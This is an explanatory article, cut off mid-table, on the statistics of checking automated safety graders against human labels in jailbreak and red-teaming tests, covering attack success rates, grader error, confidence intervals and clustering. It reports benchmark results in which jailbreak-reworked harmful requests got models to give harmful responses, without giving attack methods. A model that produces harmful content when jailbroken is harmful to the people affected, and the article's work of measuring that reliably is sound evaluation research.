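# Validating automated safety graders with few human labels

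## What a safety grader measures and how its errors distort the attack success rate

A safety grader is a program that reads a language model's response to a request and decides whether the response is harmful, or whether it is a refusal. Researchers also call it a judge, an autorater or an evaluator. Safety tests produce more responses than people can read, so published figures usually come from counting a grader's verdicts. The most common figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of requests, on which the tested model gave the harmful response sought. Graders make mistakes that change this rate. To find out by how much, researchers have people label a small part of the responses and compare those labels with the grader's verdicts. This raises the questions of how many labels are needed and how the published rate should reflect the remaining uncertainty. Epidemiologists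 were already working on these statistical questions for medical screening tests in the 1970s.

### From requests to a published rate

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an industry consortium that runs AI tests, follows the usual steps. It started with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of hazard. It put these to eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), first as written and then reworked by jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer what it would normally refuse. A grader built from several language models marked each response as violating or not violating a written standard. The share of responses marked as violating was 11.08% for the plain requests and 18.65% for the reworked ones.

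Companies also publish refusal rates. OpenAI reports that its model Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Opus 5, Anthropic reports how the model handles harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones. Grader errors affect refusal rates by the same arithmetic, with the label "refusal" replacing "harmful".

The MLCommons benchmark results cover 264 requests, eleven attacks and eight models, which makes about 23,000 responses. People labelled 859 responses, which came from 15 requests, ten attacks and twelve models. Nine reviewers read the first 40, and a single reviewer read the rest. Having so few human labels relative to the number of responses is fairly typical. One more verdict from an automated grader costs almost nothing, while human reading is slow and some of it takes expertise. An annotator who can program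 can tell whether a code snippet would work, but may have no idea whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false.

### Kinds of grader

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (trying to make a model misbehave), 66 of which report an attack success rate. Trained classifiers appear in 39 papers, prompted language models in 35, refusal-phrase matching in 14 and human annotation in 13, often in combination.

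Refusal-phrase matching is the crudest grading method. It counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of a fixed list of phrases. The list that Wan and colleagues used has 37 entries, including "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" but also "never" and "is not". Working instructions for a weapon therefore count as a refusal if they contain the word "never", and gibberish counts as a success if it contains none of the phrases.

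A trained classifier is a model tuned on labelled examples to output a verdict. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. Such a grader uses the harm categories it was trained on. OpenAI's Moderation service has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 harmful responses it missed in a test by Wan and colleagues were answers to requests for misinformation. The service also scores the response without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

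To use a prompted language model as a grader, the evaluator gives a general-purpose model the response, usually the request too, and an instruction that can be anything from one line ("on a scale from 1 to 5") to a long rubric. Scores need a cutoff to be turned into an attack success rate. On the same 1–5 judgments, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top score gave 1.3%. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that language-model graders tend to overrate the harm of useless affirmations, where the tested model agrees to help but provides nothing of use, even when the prompt tells the grader to treat these as harmless.

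A grader's verdict can be wrong only if there is a right answer to compare it with. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a model asked for fake news replies with a spoof headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza, and adds that the story is untrue. A phrase matcher counts this as a successful attack, but a human reader may well not. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish a study's success criterion from the judge used as a proxy for it, and argue that a judge's accuracy is not meaningful without a stated criterion. Studies usually take the results of a chosen human labelling procedure as the right answers, so "truly harmful" means "harmful according to that procedure", with whatever flaws the procedure has.

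### The four cells

Suppose a test yields 2,000 responses, and people following the chosen labeling procedure would label 500 of them harmful. The true rate, θ, is then 25%. Having people label every response is too expensive, so a grader grades all 2,000 and people label a random 200. Each response falls into one of four cells, depending on whether people would label it harmful and whether the grader flags it.

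| Cell | All 2,000 responses | Labelled sample of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged (true positive) | 450 | 45 |
| Harmful, missed (false negative) | 50 | 5 |
| Harmless, flagged (false positive) | 150 | 15 |
| Harmless, unflagged (true negative) | 1,350 | 135 |

The evaluator sees the right-hand column, plus the fact that the grader flagged 600 of the 2,000. The middle column stays hidden. (A real random sample would not mirror it so exactly.)

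The raw rate, p, is the share of responses that the grader flags: 600 of 2,000, or 30%. Sensitivity, q1, is the share of truly harmful responses that it flags, 450 of 500, or 0.9. Specificity, q0, is the share of truly harmless responses that it does not flag, 1,350 of 1,500, or 0.9. The false-positive rate is one minus specificity, here 0.1. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful, 450 of 600, or 75%. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.8. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, which flags harmful and harmless responses at the same rate.

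Papers sometimes misuse the terms "false negative rate" and "false positive rate", usually by dividing by the wrong total. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past (2025)* checks its grader against 270 human-labelled responses and reports a "false negative rate" of 9.6% and a "false positive rate" of 3.7%. These are 26 misses and 10 false flags, each divided by all 270 responses. The misses should be divided by the number of harmful responses, and the false flags by the number of harmless ones. The reported precision of 94.4% implies roughly 195 harmful and 75 harmless responses, so the grader missed about 13% of the harmful ones and falsely flagged about 13% of the harmless ones, more than three times the reported false positive rate.

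### Which way the raw rate errs

Flagged responses come from two places. A share θ of all responses is harmful, and the grader flags a fraction q1 of them. The remaining share, 1 − θ, is harmless, and the grader flags a fraction 1 − q0 of those. Adding the two gives

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

Chouldechova and colleagues derive this equation for attack success rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, give the same equation for language-model graders in general, but they use 1 for a correct answer, while here 1 means a harmful one. Here p is the expected rate, and the rate in any one test varies around it.

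Subtracting θ from both sides leaves the error of the raw rate:

p − θ = (1 − θ)(1 − q0) − θ(1 − q1).

That is false flags minus misses, each as a share of all responses. When harm is rare there are many harmless responses to flag by mistake and few harmful ones to miss, so the raw rate comes out too high. When harm is common it comes out too low. The two kinds of error cancel at exactly

θ = (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1).

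For the grader in the example this crossover is 0.1/0.2, or 50%. The true rate of 25% lies below it, and the raw rate overshoots by five points. A grader with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, the case that Lee and colleagues use, has its crossover at 75%. Here is the example's grader, unchanged, on sets of responses with different true rates:

| True rate θ | Raw rate p | Precision |
|---|---|---|
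| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 25% | 30% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 74% | 97% |

Precision ranges from 32% to 97% with the same grader, so precision measured on one model is a poor predictor of precision on another.

A grader's errors can make the measured attack success rate too low or too high, depending on the true rate. Because its grader misses some harmful responses, *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* concludes that its attack success rates are conservative lower bounds. The raw rate was indeed too low in the labelled sample, where people called roughly 72% of responses harmful. But with false positive and false negative rates both near 13%, the same grader would overstate the attack success rate for any model or type of request with a true rate below about 50%.

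The equation can also be written as p = (1 − q0) + J·θ, which shows that grader errors shrink the differences between models. If two models' true rates are 20 points apart and J is 0.8, their raw rates are only 16 points apart. This assumes that the grader has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate on both models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example where these differ. Two models each have a true rate of 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected attack success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens, for instance, if the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 and its false-positive rate is 0.30 on one model, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the other.

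The other is a floor. As long as J is positive, the expected raw rate cannot fall below the false-positive rate, even if every response is harmless. The MLCommons figures are inconsistent with this floor. Against its human labels, the grader missed 16.4% of violating responses and falsely flagged 37.9% of non-violating ones. A grader with those error rates should flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, but the published rate under attack is 18.65%. So the error rates from the 859 labelled responses cannot hold on the responses that the benchmark scored, and they cannot be used to correct the 18.65%. Perhaps the benchmark had more plain refusals, which are easy to grade. Maple and colleagues give a weaker warning, that the absolute rates should not be read as precise estimates and that the grader's error may vary across attacks, hazards and models.

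### Two different questions

Measuring how good a grader is and estimating the true rate of harmful responses are different problems, as data from Wan and colleagues show. They ran eight graders on the same 1,040 responses, of which one annotator had labelled 48 harmful, a true rate of 4.6%. The following figures for five of the graders come from the paper's counts of their misses and false flags.

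| Grader | Missed (of 48) | Falsely flagged (of 992) | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 94% | 98.0% | 0.92 | 6.3% |
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 85% | 97.3% | 0.83 | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no stated criteria | 16 | 16 | 67% | 98.4% | 0.65 | 4.6% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 56% | 99.4% | 0.56 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 27% | 95.5% | 0.23 | 5.6% |

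Llama Guard 3 has the highest J but overstates the attack success rate by about a third. OpenAI Moderation misses nearly three quarters of the harmful responses, yet its estimate is closer to the true rate. The GPT-4o grader matches the true rate exactly because its 16 misses and 16 false flags cancel, although a third of the responses it flags are harmless. The accuracy of these last two estimates is luck and would not hold if the true rate changed. Sensitivity and precision matter for filtering responses one by one, but publishing a rate requires knowing the net effect of the errors on the responses at hand and how uncertain that effect is.

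Statisticians divide an estimate's error into bias and variance. Bias is error that remains however large the test grows. Variance is how much the estimate would vary from one random sample to another, and it shrinks as the sample grows. A confidence interval is a range computed from the sample by a method meant to capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The share it actually achieves is its coverage.

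In the running example, an ordinary 95% interval around the raw rate runs from about 28% to 32%. It is narrow because it rests on 2,000 verdicts, but it excludes the true rate of 25% because it accounts for variance and not for the grader's bias. Grading 20,000 responses would only narrow it further around the wrong number. The 200 human labels alone give an unbiased estimate, but with a wider interval, from about 19% to 31%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 graded responses, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, except at a few values of θ.

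The approaches differ in how they use the 200 labels. Many studies use them only to check that the grader agrees with people, here on 180 of the 200, and report the raw 30%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper, solves the bias equation for θ, using the sensitivity and specificity measured on the labelled sample. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the grader's average over all the responses and subtracts its mean error on a randomly chosen labelled sample, here five percentage points. An evaluator can also sample some groups of responses more heavily than others for people to read, then reweight the results. Or the evaluator can drop the grader and report what people found, 50 harmful responses in 200. In this simplified example, Rogan–Gladen, PPI and the human labels alone all give 25%, but they differ in the width of the interval and in what must be true of the labelled sample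 for the estimate to hold.

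## How many human labels are needed to bound a grader's error rate

If the evaluator picked the labelled responses at random and the outcomes are independent, the number of harmful responses the grader judges correctly follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The same holds for harmless responses. The probability of a correct verdict is q1, the sensitivity, on a harmful response and q0, the specificity, on a harmless one. In the running example, the grader was right on 45 of the 50 harmful responses and 135 of the 150 harmless ones. The evaluator then needs to find which values of q1 and q0, both unknown, are compatible with these counts.

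### The textbook interval

Write n for the number of labels of one kind, x for the number that the grader got right, and q̂ for the observed share x/n. Most textbooks teach the Wald interval:

q̂ ± z·√(q̂(1 − q̂)/n)

The square root is the standard error, an estimate of how much q̂ would vary from one random sample to the next. For 95% confidence z is 1.96, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. For 45 right out of 50, the interval runs from 81.7% to 98.3%.

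Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this formula for scores on model evaluations. It works well for a benchmark with thousands of questions and a middling score, but a grader check often has only 50 or 100 relevant labels, and a good grader's sensitivity and specificity are close to 1.

This interval can mislead because its standard error depends on q̂ itself. If the grader gets 30 out of 30 right, q̂(1 − q̂) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if 30 labels had proved the grader perfect. With one to three errors in 50, the interval has some width, but its upper end passes 100%. More generally, a sample that happens to contain unusually few errors makes the grader look too good and the estimate look too precise.

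Adding labels improves the Wald interval's coverage more slowly than one would expect. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the exact coverage of the nominal 95% interval. With 100 observations, coverage is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6%, but 91.1% if it is 10.7%. For a true rate of 0.5%, coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 observations, then drops to 79.2% at 592.

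The drop occurs because the upper end of the interval computed from one event is just above 0.5% at 591 observations and just below it at 592. About 15% of samples of this size contain exactly one event, and at 592 observations the intervals from all of those samples miss the true value. For a grader with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, even 592 harmless labels can therefore give an interval that misses the true rate one time in five.

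Textbooks usually add a condition for safe use, such as at least five expected events of each kind. Brown and colleagues show that even when this condition is met, coverage can be as low as 87.5%, however large the sample. Requiring ten expected events of each kind raises this figure only to 92.6%.

### The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, changes one thing. For each candidate value q, it computes the standard error from q and not from the observed share. The interval consists of every q for which

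|q̂ − q| ≤ z·√(q(1 − q)/n).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in q, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

(q̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(q̂(1 − q̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval's centre lies closer to one half than q̂ does, about where it would be if the evaluator had added two right verdicts and two wrong ones to the count. For 45 right verdicts out of 50, the centre is 87% and the interval runs from 79% to 96%. The interval can't extend below 0 or above 100%, and its width is never zero.

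The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly, without a normal approximation. Its lower end is the value of q at which x or more right verdicts would have a probability of exactly 2.5%. Its upper end is the value at which x or fewer would have that probability. Software finds both as quantiles of the beta distribution, a standard distribution on the range from 0 to 1:

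lower end = the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

upper end = the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

If x equals n, the upper end is 1. This method guarantees coverage of at least 95% for every true rate and every sample size.

| Right verdicts | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 (sensitivity in the example) | 81.7% to 98.3% | 78.6% to 95.7% | 78.2% to 96.7% |
| 135 of 150 (specificity in the example) | 85.2% to 94.8% | 84.2% to 93.8% | 84.0% to 94.3% |
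| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% | 88.4% to 100% |

With 150 labels, the three methods differ by about one percentage point. The choice of method matters more with 50 labels, and it matters a great deal when the grader made no errors.

The guarantee makes Clopper–Pearson intervals wider. Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative" and recommend the Wilson interval, or the similar Bayesian Jeffreys interval, for samples of up to 40. But they also show that the Wilson interval's coverage falls to about 84% when the true error rate is around 0.18/n, or about 0.35% for 50 labels. The failures occur when a sample happens to contain an error, which puts the whole interval above the true rate. This is acceptable for an evaluator who wants to avoid trusting a bad grader, since the interval makes the grader look worse than it is. Clopper–Pearson is the better choice when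 a safety claim depends on the stated confidence holding in every case.

### Which intervals hold below 100 labels

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested eleven interval methods on simulated pass/fail data with samples of 15 to 100 items. The simulations used twelve true rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 simulated samples for each combination of rate and size. The figures for four of the methods, all with a nominal confidence of 95%, were:

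| Method | Average coverage | Worst coverage for any rate and size | Average width, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 |
| Plain bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 |

The bootstrap is popular because it needs no formula. A computer draws thousands of new samples from the observed one, with replacement, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of their averages. In these simulations, that range contained the true value an average of 69.4% of the time with 15 items and 91.4% with 100.

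The bootstrap interval fails for much the same reason as the Wald interval. Resampling draws only from the existing sample, so if the sample contains no errors, no resample contains one either, and the interval has zero width. A grader that is right 98% of the time will make no errors in 15 labels about 74% of the time. In those cases the bootstrap interval runs from 100% to 100% and misses the true value. More elaborate versions did little better on pass/fail data, and one, the studentized bootstrap, did worse, with average coverage of 74.5%. Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items.

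Average coverage depends on the true rates used in the simulation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew true rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and found that the Wald interval had 92.5% coverage at 100 items, a fairly mild shortfall. By contrast, seven of Arawjo's twelve rates lie within ten points of 0 or 100%. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results, where the bootstrap reached 95.3% coverage at 100 items. The simulations with extreme rates are the better guide for graders, because a useful sensitivity or specificity is usually 90% or more.

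Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or a simple Bayesian interval. The Bayesian interval starts by assuming that all values of q are equally likely, and takes the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1). For x = 45 and n = 50, its limits are nearly the same as Wilson's. Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their papers' titles suggest, since Miller's examples are mostly large benchmarks and theirs are small ones. For a grader, the choice of interval depends on the number of labels of one kind. A sample of 1,000 responses with 40 harmful ones is small for measuring sensitivity, because only the 40 harmful responses count.

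### When the grader makes no errors

Evaluators sometimes report that a grader agreed with people on every response they checked. The labels still leave room for errors. If the grader's true error rate is e, the probability of seeing no error in n independent labels is (1 − e)ⁿ. The largest error rate that the data leave plausible is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

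Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so

e ≈ 3/n.

If a grader matches all n human labels, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate at about 3/n. With 30 labels and no errors, the bound is about 10% (9.5% without the approximation). Bounding the error rate at 5% takes about 60 labels without an error, and bounding it at 1% takes about 300.

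The rule gives a one-sided bound, with the whole 5% risk on one side. The two-sided intervals in the earlier table allow 2.5% on each side, so their upper limits are 11% or 12% after 30 labels that show no grader errors. Either convention is sound, but an evaluator should state which one a published bound uses.

Drug safety researchers have used the rule for decades to bound the rate of side effects that no trial participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. The same caution applies to graders, because sixty labels that reveal no errors on blunt refusals bound the error rate only for blunt refusals, which nearly any grader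 can recognise.

An evaluator who plans on 60 clean labels and then finds an error needs more of them to support the same claim. The exact binomial calculation gives these numbers for a one-sided 95% bound:

| Errors found | Labels to bound the error rate at 10% | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

The evaluator has to choose the row before looking at the results. Labelling until the count fits one of the rows gives the grader several chances to pass, which lowers the confidence below 95%.

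### Labels needed for a given precision

Most graders make errors, and the evaluator then wants to know the error rate to within some margin d. Setting the half-width of the Wald interval equal to d and solving for n gives

n = z²·e(1 − e)/d².

The Wald interval is good enough for planning, which needs only a rough number, and the evaluator can still use the Wilson interval for the final result. The evaluator has to guess the error rate e in advance.

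| Margin, in points | Labels if the error rate is 5% | If it is 10% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 | 73 | 138 | 246 |
| ±3 | 203 | 384 | 683 |
| ±2 | 456 | 864 | 1,537 |
| ±1 | 1,825 | 3,457 | 6,147 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. The entry of 73 is too low, because 73 labels would be expected to include only three or four errors, too few for the formula to be reliable.

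These label counts apply separately to harmful and harmless responses, because sensitivity can be estimated only from harmful responses and specificity only from harmless ones. In the running example, the 200 labels put the grader's overall agreement with people between 85% and 93%, but only 50 of them are for harmful responses, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 79% to 96%. Estimating sensitivity to within five percentage points would take 138 harmful responses. If 25% of responses are harmful, a random sample would need about 550 responses to include that many.

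When harm is rare, a random sample contains few harmful responses for estimating the grader's sensitivity, the share of harmful responses it catches. At a true rate of 5%, a random sample of 200 contains about ten. If the grader catches nine of ten, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 60% to 98%. A random sample needs 2,000 responses to contain 100 harmful ones on average, and about 2,350 to have a 95% chance of containing at least 100. Evaluators can find harmful responses faster by sampling more heavily from responses the grader flagged, but they must then reweight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

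The test by Wan and colleagues is a real example of this. One annotator read 1,040 responses, of which 48 were harmful. Llama Guard 3 caught 45 of the 48 and wrongly flagged 20 of the other 992. If the responses were independent, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity is 83% to 98%, a width of 15 points, while the interval for its false-positive rate is only 1.3% to 3.1%.

Choosing between two graders takes still more labels. Miller gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it applies equally to two graders on the same harmful responses:

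n = (1.96 + 0.84)²·V/δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, V is the variance of the difference between the two graders' scores on a single response (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Suppose the first grader alone is right on 10% of harmful responses and the second alone is right on 5%, so their sensitivities differ by five points. Then V is 0.15 − 0.05², or 0.1475, and n is about 460. If people labelled a separate sample for each grader, and the sensitivities were 90% and 85%, each sample would need about 680 harmful responses, so it is worth running every candidate grader on the same labelled responses. Even then, 50 harmful responses are too few to reliably rank graders five points apart.

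### Several responses to the same request

These calculations assume independent outcomes. Safety tests tend to violate that assumption because they put the same request to several models and rework it with several attacks. A grader that misunderstands the subject of a request will probably misjudge many of the responses to it, much as OpenAI Moderation did with requests for misinformation. After several such errors, finding another gives the evaluator little new information.

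Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation (ICC). Here it is the correlation between whether the grader is right on one response and whether it is right on another response to the same request. The ICC is 0 if these outcomes are unrelated and 1 if, for each request, the grader is right on every response or wrong on every response.

Suppose people label k responses per request, and each outcome has variance σ². The variance of the sum of the k outcomes consists of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, and each covariance equals ICC·σ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average:

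(σ²/k)·(1 + (k − 1)·ICC)

If the k outcomes from one request were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/k. Correlation between them multiplies that variance by 1 + (k − 1)·ICC, where ICC is the intraclass correlation. This factor is the design effect, a standard quantity in survey sampling. Dividing the number of labels by it gives the effective sample size. With 200 labels, ten per request and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the labels give about as much precision as 54 independent labels.

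| Labels per request (200 in all) | Worth at ICC 0.04 | At ICC 0.3 | At ICC 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 192 | 154 | 115 |
| 5 | 172 | 91 | 51 |
| 10 | 147 | 54 | 26 |
| 20 | 114 | 30 | 13 |

To correct an interval for clustering, the evaluator can replace n in the Wilson formula with the effective sample size. If the 50 harmful responses in the running example came from ten requests, five from each, an ICC of 0.3 would reduce the effective sample size to about 23. The interval for sensitivity would then widen from 79%–96% to 71%–97%.

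The ICC for grader errors is an open question, but studies have estimated the ICC for whether tested models answer related questions correctly. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it at 0.74 for school mathematics problems made from the same template, and at about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository. Miller reports that clustering multiplied the standard error by 1.88 on MGSM, a benchmark of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages each. Squaring that gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies an ICC of 0.28. Arawjo ran benchmarks repeatedly and found a median ICC of about 0.75 for runs of the same item. The ICC for grader errors could be higher or lower than these, and an evaluator with several labels for each of many requests can estimate it directly.

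Ignoring clustering can make a confidence interval much too narrow. In Qiu's experiment, a small language model answered sets of 100 mathematics problems. When each problem came from a different template, the score varied between random draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten templates and ten variants of each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about equally wide, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Multiplying the ordinary standard error of 3.4 points by the square root of the design effect gave 9.4 points, close to the measured spread. When Qiu estimated the ICC from a pilot on other questions, the widened intervals covered the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the sets drawn from fewer templates.

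The usual correction needs no pilot. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the overlap from the sample itself. They add to the ordinary squared standard error the term

(1/n²)·Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where s is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, s̄ is the average, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses to the same request. If the grader tends to be right or wrong on whole requests, these products are mostly positive and the interval widens. On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, the standard error tripled.

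The number of requests has to be large for clustered standard errors to give reliable intervals. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, these intervals fell short of their stated coverage in small samples, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters remained reliable. Qiu tested a related method, a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of problems, and found coverage of 85% with ten templates and 53% with two code repositories. A sample with so few groups contains hardly any information about how much groups differ.

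Labeling more responses per request does not help much either, because the effective sample size approaches a ceiling equal to the number of requests divided by the ICC. The 859 labels behind the MLCommons benchmark came from 15 requests, so at an ICC of 0.3 they would be equivalent to at most 50 independent labels for either kind of error. The measured false-positive rate of 37.9% would then have an interval of roughly 26% to 52%. Even the lower end is above the 18.65% of responses that the grader flagged in the benchmark under attack, so clustering of this strength would not explain why the two figures conflict.

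With a fixed budget, then, people should label one response from each of many requests before labelling a second response from any. The benchmark's 264 requests would have allowed 264 labels without repeating a request. Many test sets have fewer requests. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the common jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some studies use as few as 40 of them. They also note that the prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set, are highly repetitive. A grader may make the same mistake on two differently worded requests for the same thing, and in that case the evaluator should treat them as one cluster.

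## Reporting the grader's raw rate after an agreement check

Many evaluators check that the grader agrees well enough with people on a labelled sample, then publish its raw rate. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this recently in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They put 370 harmful requests to five models in five wordings each, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation, and had Claude grade the 9,250 responses. One annotator labelled 185 of them without seeing Claude's verdicts. Cohen's kappa for their agreement on which responses were unsafe was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper reports Claude's raw rates, which range from 4.3% to 20.0% depending on model and wording.

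Two benchmarks from 2024, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, helped make this practice standard. HarmBench came with a fine-tuned Llama 2 model as its grader and JailbreakBench with a larger Llama 3 model, and both teams had tested their graders against human labels. According to Yang and colleagues, each team compared six graders on fewer than 650 responses and judged them mainly by agreement with yes-or-no human labels. These graders were an advance on phrase matching. When Zhou and colleagues tried a phrase matcher on their own data, it labelled less than 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

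### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of labelled responses on which the grader's verdict matches the human label. In the running example it is 180 of 200, or 90%. When harm is rare, even a useless grader can have high percent agreement. Of the 1,040 responses in the test by Wan and colleagues, 48 were harmful, so a grader that never flagged anything would agree with the annotator 95.4% of the time. OpenAI Moderation agreed less often than that, 92.3% of the time.

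Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the agreement would arise by chance. If A is the observed agreement and C the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (A − C)/(1 − C).

The calculation of C assumes that the grader and the people judge responses independently, each at their own observed rate. In the running example, the grader flags 30% of the labelled sample and people call 25% harmful. Both would then call 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of responses harmful and 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% harmless, so C is 60%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.75. A grader that does no better than chance scores 0. Researchers often describe kappa using a scale from 1977, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "almost perfect".

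Kappa can be far lower than percent agreement. Zhou and colleagues had a second grader, GPT-4o, score 250 of the responses. The two graders agreed on 95.2% of them, but kappa was only 0.67. One grader flagged 21 responses as harmful and the other flagged 19, but both flagged the same response in only 14 cases, and they disagreed on 12. Zhou and colleagues take the similar totals as a sign that their rates do not depend on the choice of grader. This is reasonable but limited evidence, because two language models can make the same mistakes.

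### The case for the raw rate

Anyone with the responses and the grader can easily reproduce a raw rate, without needing the human labels or deciding which statistical correction is right. A correction also adds sampling error from a few hundred labels.

Raw rates from the same grader can also be compared across models, at least in principle. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to always use the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models. If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on two models, its errors shrink the difference between their raw rates but leave the models in the right order, and two equally safe models get the same rate on average.

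If the raw rate is wrong because the grader is bad, the evaluator can use a better one. Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *JADES*, built a grader that splits a harmful question into as many as five weighted sub-questions. It removes irrelevant sentences from the response, scores the answer to each sub-question from 0 to 1, and counts the attack as successful if the weighted total is above 0.25. On 400 question–response pairs that people had labelled, its verdicts agreed with theirs 98.5% of the time, over nine points better than other graders. When Chu and colleagues used it to re-evaluate five attacks on four models, nearly all the success rates fell. The rate for one attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from a previously reported figure of over 93% to 69%.

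That drop is much larger than the five-point error in the running example, so improving the grader can matter more than any statistical adjustment. High agreement also limits how wrong the raw rate can be. Every disagreement is either a false flag or a miss, so with 1.5% disagreement the raw rate on the labelled pairs can be off by at most 1.5 points in either direction. Allowing for sampling error in 400 independent labels raises the limit to about three points, which many evaluators would accept.

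The limit applies only to responses like the 400 that people labelled, and a grader may do worse on a new attack. Some of the drop from 93% to 69% may also come from a difference in criteria rather than from removing mistakes. Chu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the response helps the attacker carry out the harmful task, and a grader with a looser criterion would give a higher rate without being wrong by its own standard. Their results also depend on how finely people label. With three categories (failed, partially successful and successful), agreement fell to 86.3%, and full successes made up at most a quarter of any attack's successes.

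### Why agreement does not settle the bias

Few graders reach 98.5% agreement. At 90%, the raw rate could be anywhere from ten points too low to ten points too high, depending on how the disagreements split between false alarms and misses. Of the 200 labelled responses, 50 are harmful. The following four graders each agree with people on 180 of the 200.

| Missed | Falsely flagged | Raw rate (true rate 25%) | Kappa |
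|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 15% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 10 | 25% | 0.73 |
| 5 | 15 | 30% | 0.75 |
| 0 | 20 | 35% | 0.76 |

Kappa is highest for the grader that overstates the rate by ten points, even though another grader gets the rate exactly right. Because harmful responses are a minority here, a grader that flags more responses as harmful has a lower chance agreement C, so the same 90% agreement gives a higher kappa.

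The graders that Wan and colleagues tested show the same thing with real responses. These figures can be calculated from the counts of misses and false flags.

| Grader | Agreement | Kappa | Error of the raw rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
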